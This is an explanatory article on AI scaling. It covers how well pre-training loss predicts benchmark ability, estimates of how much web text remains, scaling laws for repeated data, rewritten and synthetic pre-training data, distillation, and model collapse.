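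The index has problems too. Developers often train their models for the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks, so a change in what they train for can look like a change in general ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may have stayed steady because recent RL has not focused on such conditions. Pachocki prefers loss partly because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do.

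### How a smooth curve can produce a sudden ability

A company could predict a future model's loss quite accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do, partly because many tasks are all-or-nothing. A model gets the right answer to a 50-step calculation only if it makes no mistakes or corrects the ones it makes.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error. Its chance of completing all n steps is p^n. The loss on a step is −ln(p), so if ℓ is the average loss per step, the same chance is:

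success = e^(−nℓ)

| Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.051 | 95% | 8% |
| 0.020 | 98% | 36% |
| 0.010 | 99% | 61% |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 78% |

The loss falls by roughly half from each row to the next. The score on the long task stays near zero, then rises by more than 50 percentage points over two rows. The ability would seem to appear suddenly to someone who looked only at the long task, even though the accuracy on each step improves gradually from 90% to 99.5%.

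Averaging can also hide an improvement. If one token in a thousand belongs to a step that decides an answer, and the loss on those tokens drops by 0.1, the average loss drops by only 0.0001. OpenAI publishes its losses to two or three decimal places, so a large improvement in a model's mathematical ability might not show up in them. The published loss could also fall because the model has become better at predicting comments and variable names, without any improvement on harder tasks.

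This makes forecasts of individual abilities very sensitive to small errors. A forecaster usually predicts the loss from the training compute, and then the task score from the loss. In the 50-step example, a forecaster who expects a loss per step of 0.020 when it is actually 0.010 will predict a score of 37% instead of 61%. The same error of 0.01 hardly matters when the true loss is 0.1, because the model fails either way. So the forecast is least reliable while the ability is emerging, which is when developers would most want it.

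Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Tasks of different lengths and difficulties become possible at different losses, so averaging partly smooths out the sudden rises. This is one reason to expect loss to predict an index like the ECI better than it predicts the ability to solve open problems in mathematics.

### How closely loss predicts the index

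机器之心 gives both the loss and the index score for seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, which allows a rough test of whether loss predicts ability.

| Anthropic model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
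| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The models rank in almost the same order by loss as by score. The only exception is the August internal model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. A straight line fitted to the seven models predicts 5.6 more points for each 0.01 drop in loss. The line misses the actual scores by 1.4 points on average and by 2.6 at most, which is smaller than the uncertainty in many ECI estimates.

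But the line works badly outside the period it was fitted to. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, it predicts a score of about 155 for the three older Sonnet models, 15 to 25 points above their actual scores of 130 to 140.5. This is presumably because Anthropic used much less RL in 2024 and early 2025, and used it less well. RL may also help explain the close fit in 2026, since newer models have lower losses and have probably also had more or better RL. Some of the improvement that the line links to pre-training may therefore come from RL.

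Loss therefore seems to predict overall ability well among models that one company trains similarly at about the same time, but poorly once the later training changes. This is compatible with Kaplan's view that loss is a much better guide to ability than total training compute, because methods have improved so quickly.

He also describes ways the relationship between loss and ability could break down even with the same RL. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, or add another objective alongside next-token prediction. Either could raise the measured loss without making the finished model weaker. Developers could even move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the usual measurement would miss it. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company with a reason to report a worse figure could do so and lose almost nothing.

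A low loss does not guarantee accurate answers, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes.

Anthropic's figures also allow an early check of Pachocki's claim that smaller improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence as loss nears its floor. The index rose by 7.3 points for each 0.01 drop in loss from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and by 5.8 from Fable 5.2 to the November model. These numbers show no sign of growing returns, but they cover a short range of losses, and nobody knows how close Anthropic's models are to the floor. A ten-point gain near the top of the index might also represent a much larger improvement than one near the bottom, so the leaps Pachocki expects could be happening without appearing in the scores.

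## How much text is left, and what is repeating it worth?

The training losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models kept falling in 2026, so a shortage of text had not stopped pre-training by then. Neither company says how much text it used or how many times it repeated that text. Outsiders have to estimate the supply from the size of the web, and the value of repetition from experiments on much smaller models.

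### Counting the public web

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They started with Google's search index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One token takes up about four bytes, which gives:

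250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

They then ran simulations that drew each of these numbers from a range, and the median result was 510 trillion. The 95% range is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because the index could hold between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion pages.

As a check, they also looked at how much people write. They estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and that the yearly totals add up to about 3,100 trillion for the whole web. They treat that total as an upper limit because much of the text is on social networks and other sites that search engines can't reach.

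The raw count of 510 trillion tokens needs two adjustments to estimate how much text a developer could use. Experiments with filtering suggest that only 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as multiplying the stock by three to five. At middle values, filtering leaves about 20% of the text, or about 100 trillion tokens, and multiplying by four for repetition gives about 400 trillion "effective" tokens.

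### When would developers use it all?

The largest training datasets held about 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens, the whole stock, in about four years. The full forecast averages this trend with a projection based on how much compute developers will be able to afford, and gives a median date of 2028 with a range from 2026 to 2032. A run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

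The range of dates is much narrower than the range of stock estimates because demand grows so quickly. If the stock were four times larger, it would last only about a year and a half longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding social media posts and private messages could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using people's messages would also seriously violate their privacy.

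Text will run out sooner if developers train small models on extra data to save on running costs. If they use five times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, they need √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Datasets grow by roughly that factor each year, so the text would run out about a year earlier.

The forecast has already changed once. The original version predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). Before the revision, other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than collections of books and other curated text. That made far more text count as usable, which probably explains much of the later date in the revised forecast.

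Evidence since 2024 is mixed. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens and its next-generation models on up to 40 trillion, an increase close to the projected growth for one year. But Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10^26 FLOP is enough for about 18 trillion tokens, or 41 trillion with five times as many tokens per parameter. Both figures are far below 400 trillion, so if other companies' runs are similar in size, using all the text by 2028 would require much faster growth than the forecast assumes.

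Developers would have to start repeating text well before they use up the effective stock, though. That stock of 400 trillion tokens counts about four passes over the usable text, and a single pass provides only about 100 trillion. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, it will pass 100 trillion about a year and a half before it reaches 400 trillion.

### Publishers that block crawlers

The estimate also counts every page in Google's index as available. It doesn't account for the many publishers that now block the crawlers AI companies use to collect text but still appear in search results.

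Losing even a large share of the text would move the date by only months. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, the limit would come about four months earlier if blocking removed a quarter of the usable text, and less than ten months earlier if it removed half. These shares are illustrative. The calculation also treats all text as equally useful, but the text that disappears is likely to be better than average, because news organizations and specialist publishers have more reason to block crawlers than the owners of abandoned web pages.

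Blocking also affects new text more than old, because developers still have copies from earlier crawls. A model trained on those copies could learn plenty about ordinary English but would learn less about recent events.

### A formula for repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated text helps. The models had between 10 million and 8.7 billion parameters and trained on up to 900 billion tokens, including repeats. In the clearest comparison, two 8.7-billion-parameter models each processed 178 billion tokens. One trained only on new text, while the other made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss just 0.5% higher.

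They summarized the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. D′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla law. Model size is adjusted in a similar way. The constant R\* controls how quickly repeats lose their value. It was about 15 in the team's experiments, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

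For 10 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion | 8.5 trillion |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 105 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 149 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
| unlimited | unlimited | 160 trillion | 0 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much unique text. After 40 passes over 10 trillion unique tokens, a developer has processed 400 trillion tokens but gained the equivalent of 149 trillion unique ones. More passes cannot raise that equivalent above U + U·R\*, or 16 times the unique text.

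Repeating text lowers the loss modestly. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the part of the loss due to limited data is 0.036 after one pass over 10 trillion tokens, 0.015 after 16 passes and 0.013 at the ceiling. Sixteen passes use 16 times the compute of one pass and lower the loss by about 0.02.

### When repetition does harm

The formula is seriously flawed because D′ can never fall. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often begins to memorize it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the loss rose partway through training for some of their models, including one that made 44 passes, and the formula's loss predictions for those models were far too low.

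Lovelace and colleagues instead count every repeated token as useful, then add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with repeated text counted as new. The penalty is proportional to the number of repeats and to the model's size divided by the amount of unique text. P is a constant that depends on the training method. A more flexible version lets the penalty grow faster than the number of repeats, and it fits the experiments better.

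They tested the law against others by training the model that each one predicted would perform best with 2 × 10^19 FLOP and 500 million unique tokens.

| Law followed | Model size | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

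All three models used the same amount of compute to train, but the one with the fewest passes did best. The first and last rows differ by 0.14 in loss, which is large for a choice that requires no extra compute.

Muennighoff and colleagues had given nearly opposite advice, recommending smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants. Muennighoff's team had used constants fitted to DeepMind's training runs, which explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass losses. Refitting the constants to the team's own runs raised that to 99% and reversed the advice.

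Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. They trained each model size in single passes over various amounts of new text, then used the resulting curve of loss against data to find how much new text would have matched the loss of a given repeated run. On ordinary web text, a token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. Further passes lost value faster than Muennighoff's formula predicts, and about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

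Chai and Xiong defined a critical number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones on average. This number was four or five for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and about ten for models trained on 300. Under Muennighoff's formula, it is about 25 for any amount of training.

The difference would matter for a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. Extrapolating Chai and Xiong's relation gives a critical point of nine or ten passes, where 95 trillion tokens of training would be worth about 53 trillion new ones. Muennighoff's formula gives about 75 trillion for the same training. Chai and Xiong used none of the standard protections against overfitting, so their figure may be too pessimistic.

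Chai and Xiong also resolved an apparent contradiction about model size. Several earlier studies had found that larger models suffer more from repetition. When Chai and Xiong fixed the unique text at one billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. But when they gave larger models proportionally more unique text, the best number stayed near four at every size. The best number of passes therefore falls with model size only if the supply of unique text doesn't grow with the model, as would happen if the stock of human writing were fixed.

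The order of the repeats also matters. Repeating a section of the data several times in a row before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spacing the repeats across full passes. (Bits per byte is another unit of loss. At four bytes per token, 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.28 in the units used for the Chinchilla law.) Developers can avoid this increase by finishing each pass before starting the next.

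### Paying for better use of the same text

A developer short of text but not of compute can use methods that would be wasteful if text were plentiful. One is stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, making it harder for the model to memorize individual passages. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the usual setting cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. The higher setting made single-pass training slightly worse, so it helps only when a developer repeats the text or trains a model that is large for the amount of text.

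Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far such methods can go. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on training compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the text for each model size. With the tuned settings, larger models always did better, and the largest needed about 30 times the usual weight decay to do their best.

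They also trained ensembles, which are groups of models that start from different random numbers and learn separately. An ensemble predicts the next token by averaging its members' predictions. Each member learns slightly different patterns from the same text, so the average can be better than any single member's prediction.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, best model | 3.75 |
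| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited-size models | 3.17 |

The lower three losses are limits that Kim and colleagues extrapolated from models they trained. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the last of these losses. The best ensemble they trained, with five members of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as ordinary training would with 3.75 times as much text.

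An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having an ensemble of eight models generate text and training one small model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

The training cost is a bigger obstacle. The study's largest model had 140 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla ratio recommends for 200 million tokens. At the same proportions, a model for 10 trillion tokens would have 70 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes over the data would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, or more than $300 billion at the 10^17 FLOP per dollar assumed in the earlier cost table. An ensemble of five would cost five times that, so the limits on data and money are hard to separate.

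If demand kept growing at its old rate of 2.4-fold a year, even a fivefold gain would postpone the shortage by less than two years. But a developer could combine that gain with other improvements, and Kim and colleagues found gains of about the same size when they increased the text from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens.

The newest of these laws accounts for training compute. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) starts from an odd consequence of Lovelace's law. For 100 million unique tokens, the law predicts that the best achievable loss falls until the budget reaches about 10^18 FLOP, then rises, so a developer with more compute would get a worse model. Baron and colleagues attribute this partly to keeping the same weight decay at every scale. In their experiments, the best weight decay rose by a factor of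 about 1.6 each time the number of passes over the data doubled.

With weight decay adjusted to scale and ensembles allowed, loss fell at every budget tested. It reached 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10^20, while the older method never got below 3.35. The larger budgets were up to 12 times those used to fit the law, so the results tested its predictions beyond the fitted range, though on a very small dataset.

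Their law also estimates the training budget at which a second ensemble member becomes worth adding, about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP. That is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens, 1.4 × 10^23 for 10 billion, and 7 × 10^28 for 10 trillion. The last figure is hundreds of times the compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and it extrapolates far beyond their largest dataset of 400 million tokens. If it is even roughly right, ensembles make sense now for small specialist collections but not for the web as a whole.

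### A different exercise on each pass

Another approach is to change what the model predicts on each pass through the text. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, so a second pass repeats the same prediction problems. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. It might see "Rain ___ the match" on one pass and "Rain delayed the ___" on the next, so the same sentence provides many different prediction problems.

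This should make repetition useful for longer. Lovelace and colleagues say that Ni and colleagues' work on diffusion models shows that a model's tolerance for repetition depends on its training objective.

The drawback is again compute. Training a fairly small model, with 10 billion parameters, on a thousand passes over a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is close to the scale of a frontier training run. Even if the loss were still falling at the end, the last few hundred passes might not improve the model enough to justify the compute.

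Chai and Xiong varied the exercise for ordinary models more simply, by cutting the repeated text into tokens differently each time, so that a word might be one token on the first pass and two or three on the next. Going from 4 passes to 16 normally raised the loss by 0.218 bits per byte, but by only 0.054 with varied tokens. With four passes or fewer, the change made the models slightly worse. Varying the tokens helps once the model has begun to memorize the text, but before that it mostly makes learning harder.

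### Different words, same meaning

All of these laws assume that U, the amount of unique text, can be counted. Developers remove exact copies and near-copies, but two news agencies' reports of the same event would both remain. Kazdan and colleagues argue that such documents behave more like exact copies as models become more capable.

Their first piece of evidence comes from gradients, the adjustments that training on a document would make to a model's parameters. The researchers took 1,000 educational web pages, translated them into Chinese, French and German, and compared each page's gradient with that of its translation. In weak models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those of unrelated English pages. In stronger models, they were much more alike, so training on the translation would partly repeat what the model had learned from the original.

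They also measured how common such overlaps are. They used a program to turn each of about 190 million web pages into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for each page's closest match. A larger collection naturally contains closer matches, and the similarity between pages and their closest matches grew at a predictable rate up to about a million pages. Beyond 10 million pages, it grew much faster than that.

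The two effects reinforce each other because larger models usually train on larger collections. Kazdan and colleagues describe the result with a formula for the effective number of independent documents:

effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents in training, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of a document's gradient that comes from its meaning rather than its wording. Suppose a developer trains on 4 billion documents that contain only 1 billion distinct meanings. If ρ is 0.1, the dataset is equivalent to about 2.9 billion independent documents. A more capable model might have a ρ of 0.5, which would reduce the same dataset to the equivalent of only 1.3 billion.

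The training experiments support this less directly. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to recognize most rewordings, so they used exact copies instead, which they call a worst case. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools. The smaller models' losses followed the usual scaling curve, but the larger models' losses rose well above it. However, Chai and Xiong found the same pattern whenever they held the unique text fixed, so it can arise even if models don't recognize shared meaning. The gradient results suggest that rewordings should have a similar effect, but measuring its strength would require testing actual rewordings in a large model.

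A translation also has some value even if its gradient resembles the original's, because it teaches vocabulary and grammar in another language. Several accounts of one event may help a model learn which details are reliable. Still, if Kazdan and colleagues are right, the figure of 100 trillion usable tokens overstates how much a very capable model could learn from the web.

### How far these experiments are from the frontier

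The models in these studies are much smaller than commercial models. Muennighoff and colleagues' largest runs took about 10^22 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of 10^26. Baron and colleagues' largest budget was 10^20 FLOP, one millionth of 10^26, and none of their models had more than 398 million parameters. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 1 billion parameters and say they can't confirm that it holds at frontier scale.

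The direction of the error is hard to guess. Kazdan's results suggest that small models underestimate the harm from repetition, because they do well on limited data that would hold back a larger model. Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend when they trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, half of them from text repeated eight times. The harm was a fifth to a third smaller for a model with 1.2 billion parameters than for one with 45 million. Developers may therefore do better than the small experiments suggest if they keep enough unique text per parameter, and worse if they keep enlarging their models on a fixed stock of text.

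Most of the studies also measure loss on text similar to the training data. Kim and colleagues tested their models on three sets of science and common-sense questions, and their best ensemble scored about 9% higher on average than their best model with ordinary settings. This is some evidence that the reductions in loss are useful, but the models were trained on 200 million tokens, too few to tell whether repetition would produce the new abilities that Pachocki expects from lower loss.

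### Where the shortage comes first

The web as a whole may last for years, but text in some subjects and languages is already scarce. Ni and colleagues give languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as examples. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one large web collection leaves only about 100 million tokens in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. By their formula, repeating those tokens without limit would be equivalent to training on 1.6 billion different tokens, which at the Chinchilla ratio is enough for a model of just 80 million parameters.

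Code suffers more from repetition than prose does. Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on seven kinds of text, with 200 million unique tokens of each. After 16 passes, the loss on books had not begun to rise, while the loss on code from GitHub was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point. More predictable text generally did worse when repeated. A likely reason is that it contains less to learn, so the model starts memorizing sooner.

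Developers rarely train on a scarce subject alone. If medical text makes up 50 billion tokens and a developer wants it to fill 5% of a 10-trillion-token run, it has to be used ten times while everything else is used once. In Chai and Xiong's experiments with partial repetition, loss rose by 0.022 to 0.034 bits per byte, depending on the model and the type of text, when half of the training tokens came from text repeated eight times. Their fitted formula gives a rough estimate of about a tenth of that increase for the medical example, which is small enough for most developers to accept.

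That experiment doesn't quite match the medical case. The repeated and new text came from the same source, so the result is little evidence of how well a model learns a rare subject from ten readings of the same text. The mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to the medical case. They continued pre-training a finished 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, taken from a collection of 73 billion.

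| Further training on mathematical text | Average score on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble did slightly better than a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens. Repetition itself contributed only 1.3 points, while updating the parameters after smaller batches of text contributed 3.9 and the ensemble 4.8. The model trained on the full collection used neither smaller batches nor an ensemble, so the comparison overstates how well repetition and ensembles replace new text. It still shows that a developer with a small specialist collection can get much more from it than ordinary training does, without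 finding more text.

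## Can curated, synthetic and paid-for data replace web text?

Developers who can't find more web text can choose better pages from what they have, use models to write new text, or pay people for data. They already do all three on a large scale. How much each method can help depends on how much new information it adds, and some add very little.

### Choosing better pages

Patel and Han estimated the contribution of better data to pre-training by combining yearly model recipes with yearly public datasets. A recipe is a network design and its training settings, and theirs run from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. The first dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from the kind of Reddit-linked pages that GPT-2 trained on. Later datasets draw on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers filter them much more carefully, partly with classifiers that predict which pages will improve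 a model.

They trained the models from scratch with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, trying several model sizes at each budget and keeping the best. They then compared how much compute the old and new versions needed to reach the same benchmark score. If the 2019 dataset takes 10^19 FLOP to reach a given score and the 2025 dataset takes 8.3 × 10^17, the gain is 12-fold.

At the largest budget, the efficiency gain was 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model recipes. Because efficiency gains multiply, it is fairer to compare them in doublings, which gives about 3.6 for data and 1.9 for recipes. By that measure, data contributed about twice as much as recipes.

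Even these estimates are somewhat inconsistent. Patel and Han put the combined gain at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, but their separate estimates of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold if the gains were independent. They argue that the gains are mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. However, they trained each combination only once, and the gap between 15 and 44 suggests that the gains overlap or that at least one of the separate estimates is too high.

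The benchmarks also add noise. One recipe, NeoX, did worse on them than GPT-2 at the largest budget despite a lower loss on held-out text. Patel and Han ran at least three random seeds for their scaling curves, but they tuned little besides the learning rate, and they warn that the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars.

A bigger limitation is that the experiments were small. Their largest compute budget is 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of 10^26 FLOP. At the Chinchilla ratio, that is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, which is less text than OpenWebText contains. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of the later datasets' better pages, but not of their larger size. Patel and Han expect page quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need so much text that strict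 filtering would force dozens of passes over what remained. Many advances in model design, however, keep very large runs stable or make models cheaper to use, and neither benefit appears in a small experiment.

The easy benchmarks favour some kinds of data. The Pile, which includes research papers, code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary web English. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* had already argued that "high quality" data partly means data that resembles the tests. A programming benchmark might have ranked the datasets differently.

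Most of these datasets are also selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. Better selection lets a model learn more from each token, but these gains can't continue indefinitely on a fixed stock of pages.

### Rewriting what is already there

A model can add to the stock of training text by rewriting existing pages. It might turn a rambling blog post about tides into a clear article, a list of questions and answers, or a worked problem. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, distinguishes this from having a model write text from scratch. In a rewrite, the facts should come from the source page, while the model supplies the wording and structure.

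In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured how much rewritten text helps by training over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on the original web pages. But with larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%.

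The baseline was unfiltered web text, so ordinary filtering might have produced some of the same gain. The advantage also seemed less robust in larger models, where a high share of rewritten text worked less well.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a baseline that was harder to beat, a carefully filtered web dataset called DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores over 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.77.

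| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The mixture scored highest every time. Across the proportions tested, scores peaked at 60–80% rewritten text, about twice the best share in the Meta study.

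The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary prose, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made up mostly of questions, which pages rewritten as questions and answers resemble. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking data that matches the test's format for better data. In one comparison, the table format raised a reading-comprehension score by almost 19 points but lowered a common-sense score from 9.25 to 7.66. The best proportion therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

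Both teams also found that using a larger model to do the rewriting didn't help. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a 6.2-billion-parameter model scored 16.85 when trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter and 16.69 when the rewriter had 27 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than one with 8 billion. If rewriting mainly passed on what the rewriter knew, a much larger rewriter should have helped, so the gain seems to come from presenting the source page's information in a form that is easier to learn.

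That makes rewriting useful for pages that developers would otherwise discard. Niklaus and colleagues trained one model only on high-quality pages and another half on such pages and half on rewritten low-quality ones. The first model scored 11.82 and the second 12.99. Some of that gain came from the tutorial format, since rewriting high-quality pages instead raised the score to 14.30, but the low-quality pages still had some value. Making all the web text that filters reject usable would increase the usable stock about fivefold, but would postpone a shortage by less than two years.

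Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from generating synthetic training data. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $30,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Ten trillion tokens would cost about $600,000 at the same rate.

These experiments don't settle whether rewriting can make up for a shortage of text, because the comparison models had plenty of fresh web pages. Patel and Han point out that the missing test is whether rewriting a small, high-quality collection works better than training on it several times. Kazdan and colleagues found that capable models treat rewordings partly as copies, which suggests that the advantage of rewriting will shrink as models grow.

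### Stronger models and answers that pass a check

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, can give the student model information that no source page contained. This information comes from the stronger model's training, including RL. Because the stronger model already has it, distillation helps companies that are behind more than it helps the leading company.

Training data generated by a frontier model can be cheap. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I learned this week* guesses that a trillion tokens of output might capture most of what such a model can do. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $25 million. The guess may be far off, but even ten times as many tokens would cost less than many training runs. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained on its models'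 outputs.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel takes this as evidence that data drives progress, because a competitor can copy data through a public interface but can't copy training tricks that way. This evidence is weak because published research and departing employees also spread methods quickly.

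To go beyond existing models, a developer can have a model attempt many problems and keep only the answers that pass a check. The check adds information the model lacked about which of its attempts are right. If one attempt in eight is right, picking it out provides log₂(8), or three bits. If one in 64 is right, picking it out provides six bits, but finding it takes eight times as many attempts. If no attempt is ever right, the model gains nothing, as in RL.

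The check has to be very reliable when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems and 2% are right. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones keeps 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so about a third of the new training data is wrong.

Formal proofs avoid most of this problem, because a program can check every step. Code is less reliable, since a wrong program may pass a weak set of tests. For an essay or a business plan, the checker is usually another model, which may make mistakes similar to those of the model it is checking.

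### Model collapse

All of these methods add model-written text to the training data, and so does crawling a web that contains more and more of it. The best-known warning about this came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They finetuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, finetuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations.

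Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one, and found that later generations got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Their output contained more and more of the sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some errors that the original would never have made. The researchers called this model collapse and found that the rare parts of the data disappear first.

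The main cause is sampling. Suppose an unusual expression appears in one sentence in 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 sentences. The chance that none of them contains the expression is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If none does, the expression is missing from the next model's training data, so that model can't pass it on. Each repetition of the process permanently removes more rare expressions.

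The experiment probably exaggerated the speed of this loss, because the team generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones. When they gave each new generation a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most earlier studies had discarded the old data at each step. They trained successive generations of small language models on short children's stories. The loss rose from one generation to the next when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and added each new batch of output. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data came from models.

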